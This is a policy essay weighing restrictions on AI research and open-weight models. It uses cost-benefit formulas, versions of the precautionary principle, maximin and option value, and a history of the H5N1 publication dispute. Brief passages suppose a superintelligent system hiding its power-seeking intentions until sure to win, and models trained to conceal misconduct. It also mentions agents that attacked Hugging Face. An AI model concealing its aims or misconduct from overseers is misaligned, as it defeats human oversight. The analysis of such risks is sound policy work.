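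Some users would have nothing without open models. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal, and a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for a language with almost no commercial market. The evidence that open models benefit whole countries is much thinner. *Beyond the Binary* cites figures from GitHub, where programmers share code. In 2024, GitHub hosted nearly 150,000 open projects in generative AI, 98% more than a year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. GitHub attributes the surge only indirectly to open tools.

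Free weights do not remove every barrier to using a model. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a difficulty, and the share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower for open models than for closed ones. A university with no budget for computers gains little from being allowed to download a very large model.

### Power, and LeCun's Project Tapestry

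LeCun cares most about who controls the information people receive. Kapoor and colleagues support part of his argument, because when anyone can change a model, more people decide what it may say and more firms can compete to build products on it. But they doubt that open models will weaken the few companies that supply chips and computing power. They estimate that the computing to train Llama 2 alone would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices (3.3 million GPU hours at $1.80 an hour).

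Artzi asks who will pay to train open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a model requires buying hardware and electricity. Companies currently provide most of the money, and most of the leading open models are Chinese. A country that uses them avoids depending on American companies but still relies on Chinese ones to keep publishing, and those companies may do so only while it suits them or their government.

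LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, run by the AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 members. LeCun is the Alliance's chief science adviser. Each partner trains a shared model on its own data and computers, then sends only the updated weights to the others. The partners merge these weights into one base model, which each may adapt and own. According to Belshaw's transcript of the New York speech, LeCun had promoted the idea for almost three years and had failed to persuade Meta's leaders to take a major role.

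The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) reports modest first results. By 1 September 2026, four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained models together without moving any training data. When the partners merged their weights half as often, with the same total training, the result was about a third worse. In one run, the Indian site had better equipment than the Australian one, finished early, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. Such mismatches are a problem for a project meant to include countries with few computers.

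Further training on culturally specific material changed a model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. This finding is relevant to LeCun's hope that local versions will protect cultural diversity. The Alliance plans to build a small base model by the end of 2026 and to attempt a frontier model from summer 2027, if it finds the money, data and computers.

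A ban on open weights would therefore deprive Tapestry's partners of the prospect of a strong model, since they do not have one yet. MIRI's draft treaty would affect them sooner, because it restricts research into training across scattered computers outside monitored facilities. LeCun is building Tapestry so that no single authority controls a training run, which would also make Tapestry hard to monitor.

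### Do companies exaggerate the danger to shut out competitors?

If the warnings are false, society suffers these losses for no benefit. Andrew Ng, who teaches AI and invests in it, wrote in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) that some companies "would rather not compete with open-source" and were exaggerating the risks, as were some non-profits and individuals. He argued that this helped legislators justify rules that would hamper open development. LeCun has accused Amodei of the same thing. The result is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape its rules to protect themselves.

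There is some evidence for the charge. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about powerful open models, and both would gain if the government made such models harder to release. The White House has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, which gives Anthropic a particular grievance. When the June order affected its own products, Anthropic objected that other models could do the same things, an argument that developers of open models use constantly. As The Next Web observes, Anthropic can defend selling a model it controls and oppose the release of weights without contradicting itself, but the position is also very convenient for it.

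OpenAI's conduct suggests that public pressure matters as well. On 24 July, 25 companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter hosted by Microsoft. OpenAI signed only over the following weekend, days after Axios had described it as allied with Anthropic against open models. More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed, but Anthropic did not.

Other evidence doesn't fit the charge well. Amodei wants compulsory tests for closed models as well as open ones, but would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply, while OpenAI backed a milder version. Such rules would cost Anthropic money, but a rich company can bear a fixed cost more easily than a small rival, so legislators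 should look closely at where the exemption ends.

Anthropic's warnings may also have hurt the company. The *Financial Times* counted words about risk, regulation or restrictions in public statements from 2026 and found about five per thousand for Anthropic and 0.6 for OpenAI, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). Critics accuse Anthropic of helping to bring on the June order with these warnings. If Anthropic meant the warnings to hurt its competitors, the plan backfired badly.

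Ng's letter would support the charge much better if it included internal documents showing that a company's staff disbelieved its warnings, or an example of a company that backed a rule until the rule applied to itself.

The charge also doesn't explain why people with nothing to gain from closed models share the concern. Bengio and Hinton do not sell such models. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to be very dangerous, would require the leading companies to reveal their research, a policy those companies are unlikely to fund. Academics can benefit from alarm through grants and attention, but that is a separate accusation and needs its own evidence.

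Supporters of openness have interests too. Artzi, who discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, argues that self-interest on every side has kept the debate shallow. Nvidia benefits when many firms train models, because it sells more chips and none of those firms is strong enough to design its own. Hugging Face makes its money by hosting models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates from Hugging Face data that the short-term gains from openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a developer, so companies that publish their models are presumably seeking some later advantage. A committee that excluded every witness with an interest would have very few people to hear.

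A committee should give a warning less weight when its source profits from alarm. Suppose the committee thinks a danger is 20% likely. A disinterested expert might warn of it 90% of the time if it is real and 20% of the time if it is not, so the expert's warning raises the committee's estimate to about 53%. A company that profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the danger is real and 70% of the time if it is not, so its warning raises the estimate only to about 24%. Treating the company's motive as a refutation would mean lowering the estimate below 20%, which nothing justifies. The sensible response to such a company's warning is to have somebody else test the model, as Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview.

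### Precaution without secrecy

Some of the people most worried about AI want more research in public. Ajeya Cotra of METR helped produce a report in May 2026 on the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. Cotra (2026) writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that METR had to justify every question in advance as clearly relevant to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, but not for a full description of how a company trained its models. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked before others saw them. For months only a few people at METR could discuss all the material. When others saw it, they quickly raised considerations that METR had missed.

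Cotra concludes that outsiders must see the research to judge the danger, because nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter. Secrecy therefore keeps people from learning which practices are dangerous enough to restrict, and its advocates should care about that as much as the critics do.

The AI Futures Project builds this idea into Plan A, its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) introduced. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI jointly. Everyone could see nearly everything that any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and anyone could run the same experiments. If a government disliked something it saw, the parties would discuss it and perhaps ban it. The weights would stay inaccessible, even to the researchers, and customers' data would remain private.

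Plan A thus reverses common practice among open developers, who publish the weights and keep much of the method private. It also contradicts MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban publishing methods that make training much cheaper. Both proposals come from people who fear superintelligence and want to slow it down, so that fear alone does not decide whether research should be public.

The obvious objection is that people who can see a dangerous method can copy it. Recht predicts that if a fully open model as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 existed, outsiders would learn within months to train it a thousand times more efficiently. He presents this as a benefit, but it also shows how serious the objection could be. A gain that large would move a training run from the draft treaty's upper limit to below the level that requires approval. The plan's drafters accept that algorithms will spread and rely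 on controlling computing power instead, but those controls would have to become stricter every time somebody published a better method.

Cotra acknowledges that companies would also lose extremely valuable trade secrets and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for a weaker approach based on outside auditors, and METR is trying to develop one.

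Her argument is strongest for facts about how companies train, test and supervise their models, because those facts mainly help people judge danger. It gives little support for publishing the formula of a nerve agent or a working attack on a hospital's software. A journal can usually publish enough evidence of a danger for experts to check, and withhold the instructions for causing harm. When the evidence and the instructions are the same, as with some mathematical attacks, the editor can't publish one without the other.

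### How the count goes wrong

A restriction's cost is the benefit people lose because of it. Critics often also count benefits that people would keep. The companies that signed the July letter defend open weights by citing their value to factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms. That is a good argument against banning all open models, but a poor one against a rule for the most capable ones. The White House's first plan for voluntary tests would have exempted lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*), so it would not have covered the model on the cassava farmer's phone.

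The benefits lost to a restriction depend heavily on which models it covers. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with more than 100 billion parameters account for 1% of all downloads to date and those with fewer than a billion for 83%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). A rule for the largest models could still sacrifice much more than 1% of the benefits, because a company may download a large model once and serve millions of people with it. The popularity of open models on OpenRouter also suggests that the large ones are heavily used.

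| Rule | Benefits at risk | Benefits to leave out of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding one detail of a paper | Repeating that part of the work | The finding itself, and all open models |
| Tests before release of the most capable models | Early access, and any model that fails | Small models, papers, models already public |
| Ban on open weights above a set level of ability | Outside study and cheap private use of new frontier models | Small models, papers, models already public |
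| Ban on research into cheaper or scattered training | New methods, and joint projects such as Tapestry | Applied work such as medical diagnosis |

People on both sides also change the baseline when it suits them. A critic may fairly say that withholding Amazon's Ergo would have denied criminals very little, because a better Chinese open model was already public, but the same is true of most scientists and small firms, except those who will not use a Chinese model. A committee that measures the added risk against the tools already available has to measure the added benefit the same way.

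Advocates of restriction tend to make the opposite mistake and leave out benefits spread across many people. If 200,000 small firms each save $500 a year with an open model, the total is $100 million, but no firm will send a witness to a hearing over $500. Lost discoveries are even harder to represent, because nobody can name the paper a student would have written. A committee that cannot estimate such a benefit should record it as unknown, because whoever later compares the lost benefits with the risks will read a blank as zero.

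The cost of a restriction depends as much on how long it lasts as on what it covers. If an open model would save its users a billion dollars a year, a three-month delay for testing would cost them about $250 million. A permanent ban on that one model would cost about the same if an equally good open model appeared three months later, but a ban on all such models would cost the full billion every year.

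## Choose a rule for deciding under uncertainty

Suppose two members of a release committee agree that a paper has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, and agree on how much good would be lost by withholding it. They may still vote differently, if one thinks the danger is unlikely enough to accept and the other thinks it is intolerable even at those odds. More evidence won't settle their disagreement, because they are applying different rules. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) described a similar dispute over genetically modified food, in which many Europeans favoured strict regulation because real harm was possible, while many Americans opposed it because the likely benefits were far greater than the likely harms.

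### The break-even probability

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights each outcome by its probability. Let p be the probability that a publication leads to catastrophe, L the loss if it does, r the share of that risk that a restriction removes, and C the cost of the restriction. Without the restriction, the expected loss is p × L. The restriction removes a share r of that loss, so it pays if

p × L × r > C, or equivalently p > C / (L × r).

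The right-hand side of the second formula is the **break-even probability**, the probability of catastrophe above which a restriction's expected benefit exceeds its cost.

Suppose L is $10 trillion, or a million deaths if the committee values each life at $10 million, close to the figure American regulators use. A restriction that costs $1 billion and removes a fifth of the risk (r = 0.2) breaks even when p is 1 in 2,000. If it removes only a fiftieth (r = 0.02), it breaks even when p is 1 in 200. An error in r changes the answer as much as an error in p, though committees tend to argue about p.

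In the invented pandemic example, the release added about a 0.45% chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people. A restriction costing $1 billion a year would be worth nine times its cost if r were 0.2, but slightly less than its cost if r were 0.02.

In the formula, p is the probability of a catastrophe due to the one paper being considered. A common mistake is to use the probability of any AI catastrophe instead. If someone puts that probability at 3% and attributes a thousandth of it to the paper, p is about 1 in 33,000, far below either break-even figure.

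A committee can often give only a range for p. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that a range may be enough. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion should go ahead, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits lie. Similarly, a committee that can say only that p is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50 should restrict publication if the break-even is 1 in 2,000. If the break-even is 1 in 200, it falls inside the range and the formula can't be used to decide. This will often happen, because forecasts of extinction differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

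### When publication also helps defenders

The formula so far assumes that publication only adds danger. Suppose it also lowers the probability of catastrophe by q, because defenders learn from it, and that a restriction takes away a share s of that protection. The restriction then pays only if

L × (r × p − s × q) > C.

Attackers may find substitutes for the withheld material, while hospitals and universities obey the rule and go without. In that case, s could be close to 1 even though r is only 0.2. The restriction would then increase the risk of catastrophe whenever publication helped defenders more than a fifth as much as it helped attackers. For example, if p and q were both 1 in 2,000, the restriction would remove a danger of 1 in 10,000 and a protection of 1 in 2,000. The chance of catastrophe would rise by 1 in 2,500, before counting any other harm from the restriction. Managed access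 can reduce s by giving defenders the material.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law, and its best-known versions differ greatly. Under a weak version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government following this version doesn't have to wait for proof before acting. But it isn't required to restrict anything, and any measure it takes must still be cost-effective.

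About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. They called for precaution against any activity that threatens health or the environment, whether or not the damage would be serious, and wrote that the activity's proponent "should bear the burden of proof". If a journal applied this rule to AI research, authors would have to show that their papers were safe. Hardly any could, because nobody can list everything that readers might do with a paper.

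Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak version, which he says no reasonable person could reject, but rejects the strong one because "it leads in no direction at all". Regulation also carries risks. Long trials of new medicines protect patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Applied consistently, the strong principle therefore forbids both the activity and the ban. It would also forbid both releasing and withholding an AI model that is good at hacking, because nobody can prove that either will do no harm. Without the model, a hospital may be unable to find the flaws in its own network.

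Sunstein thinks people overlook the problem because they look at one danger at a time, feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and neglect probability when an outcome frightens them. That warning applies to this debate, because people can picture a machine that kills everyone much more easily than the discoveries that restrictions might prevent.

Sachs (2011) defends the strong principle in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Its value, for Sachs, is that it pushes firms to research the dangers of their activities. This defence works fairly well for an AI company, which can test its model before release, but less well for a mathematician with a theoretical paper, who has no experiment to run.

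In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend the precautionary principle by making it proportionate. He says that anyone who uses the principle must specify how serious the harm must be, how much evidence is enough, and which precaution follows. The precaution must then pass two tests. The first is consistency, which means that the same version of the principle must not also recommend against the precaution. The second is efficiency, which means that people should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the first test.

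Suppose a committee adopts the rule "if there is some evidence that an action could cause mass death, do not take it". It wants to withhold a biological model because terrorists might use it to make a pathogen. But there is equally good evidence that withholding the model would delay a vaccine and cause as many deaths. The rule then forbids both releasing and withholding the model, so withholding fails the consistency test. The committee could instead give the model only to vetted vaccine researchers. If both this option and a more expensive one pass the test, the committee should choose the cheaper one on grounds of efficiency.

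Precaution in this sense can be milder than a ban. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* includes further study among the precautions that a version of the principle can recommend. Sunstein suggests that under the weak version, weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation. On that scale, a laboratory trial too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success would be a good reason to fund a larger trial but a poor reason to ban a model.

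### When nobody knows the probability

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Sunstein thinks AI may be a case of uncertainty. He sees no basis for saying whether the chance that it will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. If he is right, we cannot use the break-even formula to decide, because we have no p to compare with the threshold.

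The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours the second because a slap on the wrist is less bad than a bullet. Following John Rawls, Gardiner supports using the rule when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up, and the rejected option could end in disaster. He adds that the disaster must be realistic.

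Leaving the list of toxic molecules out of the drug-discovery paper comes close to meeting these conditions, since readers lost almost nothing. A ban on research into cheaper training does not, because the gains it would sacrifice could be very large. Sunstein makes the same objection to eliminating all of AI's worst cases. He also imagines a society facing many potential catastrophes of unknown probability. If it paid to eliminate even one, it might have nothing left to spend on serious harms that it knew to be 90% likely. Steel objects instead that when Gardiner's conditions hold, rival rules agree with maximin, so these easy cases give little guidance for harder ones.

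Maximin has another weakness when a committee applies it to a single paper. As Steel describes Gardiner's rule, the precaution must ensure that the catastrophe does not happen. Withholding one paper rarely does that, because another group may publish the same result. The worst outcome of publishing is then a catastrophe, and the worst outcome of withholding is the same catastrophe plus the lost research, so a committee that applied maximin strictly would publish. Anyone who argues from the worst case therefore has to show that the restriction would rule it out, and this can be shown for very few measures short of a worldwide ban.

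Sunstein's own rule is more flexible. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) holds that precautions against worst-case scenarios make sense when catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, he warns that eliminating the worst case can cause far worse problems. In his 2024 essay, he proposes that regulators ask how much worse the worst case is than the other outcomes and what they would give up to avoid it, since they can often answer both questions without probabilities. He concedes that no simple rule settles the hardest cases, but thinks strong measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn. Advocates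 of restriction can cite him if they also show why waiting would be imprudent.

The rules can lead to different decisions in the same case. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and withholding it would cost $1 billion and reduce the risk by a fifth. Another group might publish something similar, and the release might help defenders.

| Rule | Answer | What could change the answer |
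|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Withhold, for an expected benefit of $2 billion | Withholding removes more than 1 in 10,000 of protection |
| Weak precaution | Uncertainty is no excuse for publishing | Withholding is not cost-effective |
| Strong precaution | Neither publish nor withhold | Somebody proves one of the two safe |
| Steel's proportionality | The cheapest precaution that passes the consistency test | No precaution passes |
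| Maximin | Publish, since the catastrophe is possible either way | The restriction would rule out the catastrophe |

### Large stakes and invented probabilities

Critics object that anyone can justify any restriction by claiming a large enough loss. With r at 0.2 and a cost of $1 billion, raising L from $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion lowers the break-even probability from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000, and raising L another hundredfold lowers it to 1 in 20 million. Somebody who counts the lives of all future generations can claim a much larger loss still.

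Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In a dialogue published in 2009, Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. However unlikely Pascal thinks the mugger is to keep his word, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the bargain look good.

The objection is sound when the possible loss L has no limit and no evidence supports the probability p. If p is 1 in 20 million, nobody can tell a dangerous paper from a harmless one. The argument for restricting a paper could also justify publishing it, because the paper might have a tiny chance of containing the idea that prevents extinction. An enormous L multiplies both chances, so the decision depends on which of two invented probabilities is larger.

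The objection to a restriction is much weaker when the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000 and there is some evidence of danger. Sunstein thinks even a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, and people routinely insure themselves against unlikely losses. A committee can guard against Pascal's mugging by fixing L before anyone estimates p, and by counting a route to catastrophe only if somebody has tested at least one of its doubtful steps.

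Advocates of restriction reply that a committee that refuses to estimate a probability still acts as if it had one. If a restriction would cost $1 billion and remove a fifth of a $10 trillion danger, a committee that publishes anyway is acting as if the probability of that danger were below 1 in 2,000. The economist Milton Friedman thought one could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein agrees that choices imply probabilities, but he points out that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers without this showing that they know the odds. The committee therefore cannot avoid taking a position on the risk, but this doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable.

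The implied probability also depends on which losses the committee includes in C. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom can be expressed as a higher C for compulsory measures. If a legislature thought the loss of freedom was as bad as losing another $19 billion, the break-even probability would rise from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 100. A laboratory that delays its own paper causes no such loss, so it could be right to delay a paper that the legislature would be right not to restrict.

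### What a delay can buy

A laboratory can publish a withheld result later, but it cannot take back a published one. Withholding therefore has what economists call option value, the value of keeping a choice open while there is more to learn.

Suppose the paper has a 1 in 4,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, with the same $10 trillion loss and r of 0.2. Withholding it permanently would cost $1 billion, twice the expected benefit of $500 million. But suppose a six-month delay would cost $50 million, and tests during those months would have an even chance of revealing the danger if it exists. The delay would then have an expected benefit of $250 million. If the tests also raised a false alarm for one harmless paper in ten, and the laboratory permanently withheld those papers, the expected cost would rise by about $100 million, to $150 million, which is still less than the benefit.

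Nearly all of that value comes from the tests. If nobody plans to learn anything during the six months and no defender will use the time to make repairs, the delay costs $50 million without any benefit.

Delaying publication also does irreversible harm when it holds up a treatment and patients die waiting for it. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* argues more generally that there are sometimes irreversible harms on every side of a problem, and that regulation can cause them.

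Joseph Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, tries to compare the irreversible losses on both sides. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and his subject is slowing the development of advanced AI, not withholding papers. He assumes that a safe superintelligence could greatly extend lives and reduce other dangers to civilisation, so each year of delay would prolong those risks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 percentage points, counting the survival of civilisation, and 1 percentage point, counting individual deaths.

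Carlsmith thinks delay could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom considers only people alive today and concludes that a delay of more than a few years would generally be bad for them. In Bostrom's model, even a 99% risk of death from superintelligence would not by itself justify a long delay, because the case for waiting depends on how fast the risk falls in the meantime. Carlsmith objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, but he similarly thinks advocates of restraint are wrong to treat a 1% risk as enough to justify restriction however fast safety is improving, or to demand something close to proof before lifting a restriction.

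Nobody has measured how fast a delay reduces the risk, so Carlsmith's conclusion rests on his judgement that early safety research would make quick progress. A sceptic who expects no catastrophe will see no risk to reduce. Carlsmith is challenging people who accept that survival might sometimes require restraint but still oppose it in all circumstances, which he considers a plan to die if restraint proves necessary.

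He also lists ways that restraint could make matters worse. It could concentrate power over AI, give authoritarian states an advantage, provoke a backlash without improving safety, or delay progress that then arrives too suddenly for society to adapt. He still favours "building the brakes", meaning giving governments the ability to slow AI down if stronger evidence shows that they need to. This is another use of option value, and it sacrifices much less than slowing AI now. *The Closing Window* adds a reason not to delay this work too long, because governments that later decide to restrain AI may no longer be able to.

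### Acting before the first warning

The option to restrict publication later is useful only if a warning comes in time to use it. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander says he thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts, and even overreacts, once one has begun. He therefore recommends pressing for early action "only when waiting until the first foreshock would be too late".

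By this test, Alexander would act early against an AI takeover. A superintelligent system that wanted power would hide its intentions until it was sure to win, and the research needed to control it could take years. He would not act early against criminals who hack with open models. They might do billions of dollars of damage, but people would notice and governments would respond long before the internet collapsed. He expects bioterrorism to give similar warning. Most such attacks kill nobody, and AI would make terrorists more effective gradually, reaching a twofold increase before a thousandfold one. He thinks a single AI-assisted attack that killed two people would be enough to make the government ban open models.

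Alexander himself raises the best objection to his view of bioterrorism, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that AI could go from slightly increasing the danger to enormously increasing it before anyone attempts an attack. RAND counted 36 biological attacks in fifty years, or about 0.72 a year. If attacks happen at random at that rate, the chance of none in two years is roughly 24%. Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If it tripled their frequency, the chance of two years without an attack would fall to about 1%. However, an attack that killed nobody might not alarm anyone, and investigators might never learn that AI had helped.

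His case for acting early on takeover assumes that the first dangerous system will also be clever enough to hide. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not, since they left long records of their reasoning. We may therefore get warnings from weaker systems that we would not get from a superintelligence. This is only somewhat reassuring, because people could respond to such warnings by training models to hide misconduct better.

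Alexander's test also needs adapting for someone with the power to decide. He is advising campaigners on how to use limited political influence, but a laboratory does not use up any influence by holding back its own model. A ban after the first attack would not recall the attackers' copies of the model, so waiting is acceptable only if society could tolerate what attackers might do with them.

### Who should apply the rule

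A laboratory that withholds a result achieves little if others publish it, so r depends partly on what others do. Carlsmith shows that such races need not be prisoner's dilemmas, although people often describe them that way. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best to rush ahead whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you would probably do better to hold back too.

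Laboratories with a dangerous finding may be in what game theorists call a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares alone. If each laboratory is sure that the others will publish, each has a reason to publish first, and their belief can become self-fulfilling. A credible agreement to wait could make all of them better off.

Even well-meaning groups will disagree about which findings are dangerous. If several groups have the same finding and any of them can publish it, the decision falls to whichever group is most optimistic about the consequences. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. One of their examples is a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish.

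Suppose nine laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. If all nine agreed to follow a majority vote, at least five would have to make the same mistake, which has a chance of about one in 1,100. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommend that a laboratory in this position give weight to what the others think, for example by talking to them or accepting a vote.

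This is a good argument for consulting other laboratories before publishing something dangerous, but not for giving every reviewer a veto. If any of nine reviewers could block a paper, and each independently blocked 10% of safe papers by mistake, together they would block 61% of safe papers. A majority vote guards against both blocking safe papers and publishing dangerous ones, but it works much less well if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as nine laboratories easily could if they all relied on the same company's test.

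## Check whether the restriction would work and is lawful

Withholding a dangerous result helps only while the people who would misuse it cannot get it elsewhere. They may get it if another group discovers it too, somebody leaks it, or a researcher publishes it in a country where the restriction does not apply. A government also needs the legal power to impose a restriction, and the law protects some kinds of publication much better than others.

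### How long a secret can last

Scientists often make the same discovery independently, because they read the same papers and work on the same problems. In 1970 James Ellis, of the British eavesdropping agency GCHQ, thought of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997, but Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea in 1976. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), America's National Security Agency (NSA) acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, though it regarded their technique as classified. British secrecy kept the idea from the public for about six years, and after 1976 it hid little except that Ellis had thought of it first.

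Leaks can end a secret much faster. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. National borders also limit restrictions. In *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), the biologist Ron Atlas says that the United States can classify American research but not foreign research, so compulsory controls will not work in a global field.

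Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups each have a 10% chance per year of finding and publishing a withheld result, and that 50 people who know it each have a 1% chance per year of leaking it. The chance that it stays secret is then about 88% for a month, 46% for six months, 21% for a year (0.9¹⁰ × 0.99⁵⁰) and 1% for three years. If a national law stopped six of the ten groups from publishing, the one-year chance would rise only to about 40%.

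A short delay is much easier to maintain than permanent secrecy, and it may be all defenders need. For example, the makers of DNA-screening software improved their products before the paper on its weaknesses came out. A secret tends to get out sooner when researchers announce a result and withhold only the method, because rivals then know the problem can be solved and have a reason to look for the solution.

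### The bird-flu papers

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered the bird-flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human influenza. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had obtained a similar result with less virulent strains. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

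The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. In December all 23 members voted to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help somebody misuse the work. Scientists who needed the details would get them privately. The journals agreed, though *Science* wanted a written plan for distributing the missing material. Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp there was no good international mechanism for doing this and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

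In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that the pause eventually lasted a year. The pause gave American officials time to draft funding rules for this kind of research and consult influenza scientists about them. But it covered experiments, not publication, and both papers were published while it was in effect.

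A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 called for full publication, and the US government asked its advisory board, NSABB, to reconsider. Both authors had revised their papers and clarified how the altered viruses behaved. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. The majority thought neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to make a virus both highly lethal and airborne. They also hoped the findings would help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States withheld information about a shared threat.

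The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse. They also doubted that it would help health officials, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. CTV News reported that Michael Osterholm, a flu expert on the board, later complained that the meeting had been "one-sided". The organisers had told members how useful the findings would be for surveillance, but not how poor the surveillance was. His complaint seems fair, because a benefit that depends on working surveillance should count for less if nobody has it. *Nature* published in May 2012 and *Science* in June.

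The Dutch government had more power than the American board. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright, but no law let them. They told him that he needed an export licence to send it to an American journal. He faced up to six years in prison if he published without one. He applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

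Erasmus then went to court over the principle. European export rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work qualified, although he had elsewhere described it as a search for ways to prevent bird flu. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court said judges should read the exemption strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research. In 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue about. The courts therefore never settled whether the government could demand a licence for a scientific paper. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in biosecurity policy, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed it still could.

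Critics of restriction conclude that partial secrecy does not work. Experts who had voted unanimously to withhold details reversed themselves within four months, both papers were published, and there is no known attack based on either. The lack of a known attack is weak evidence that publication was safe. Even if the papers had created a 1 in 200 chance of an attack each year, the chance of no attack in fourteen years would be 93%.

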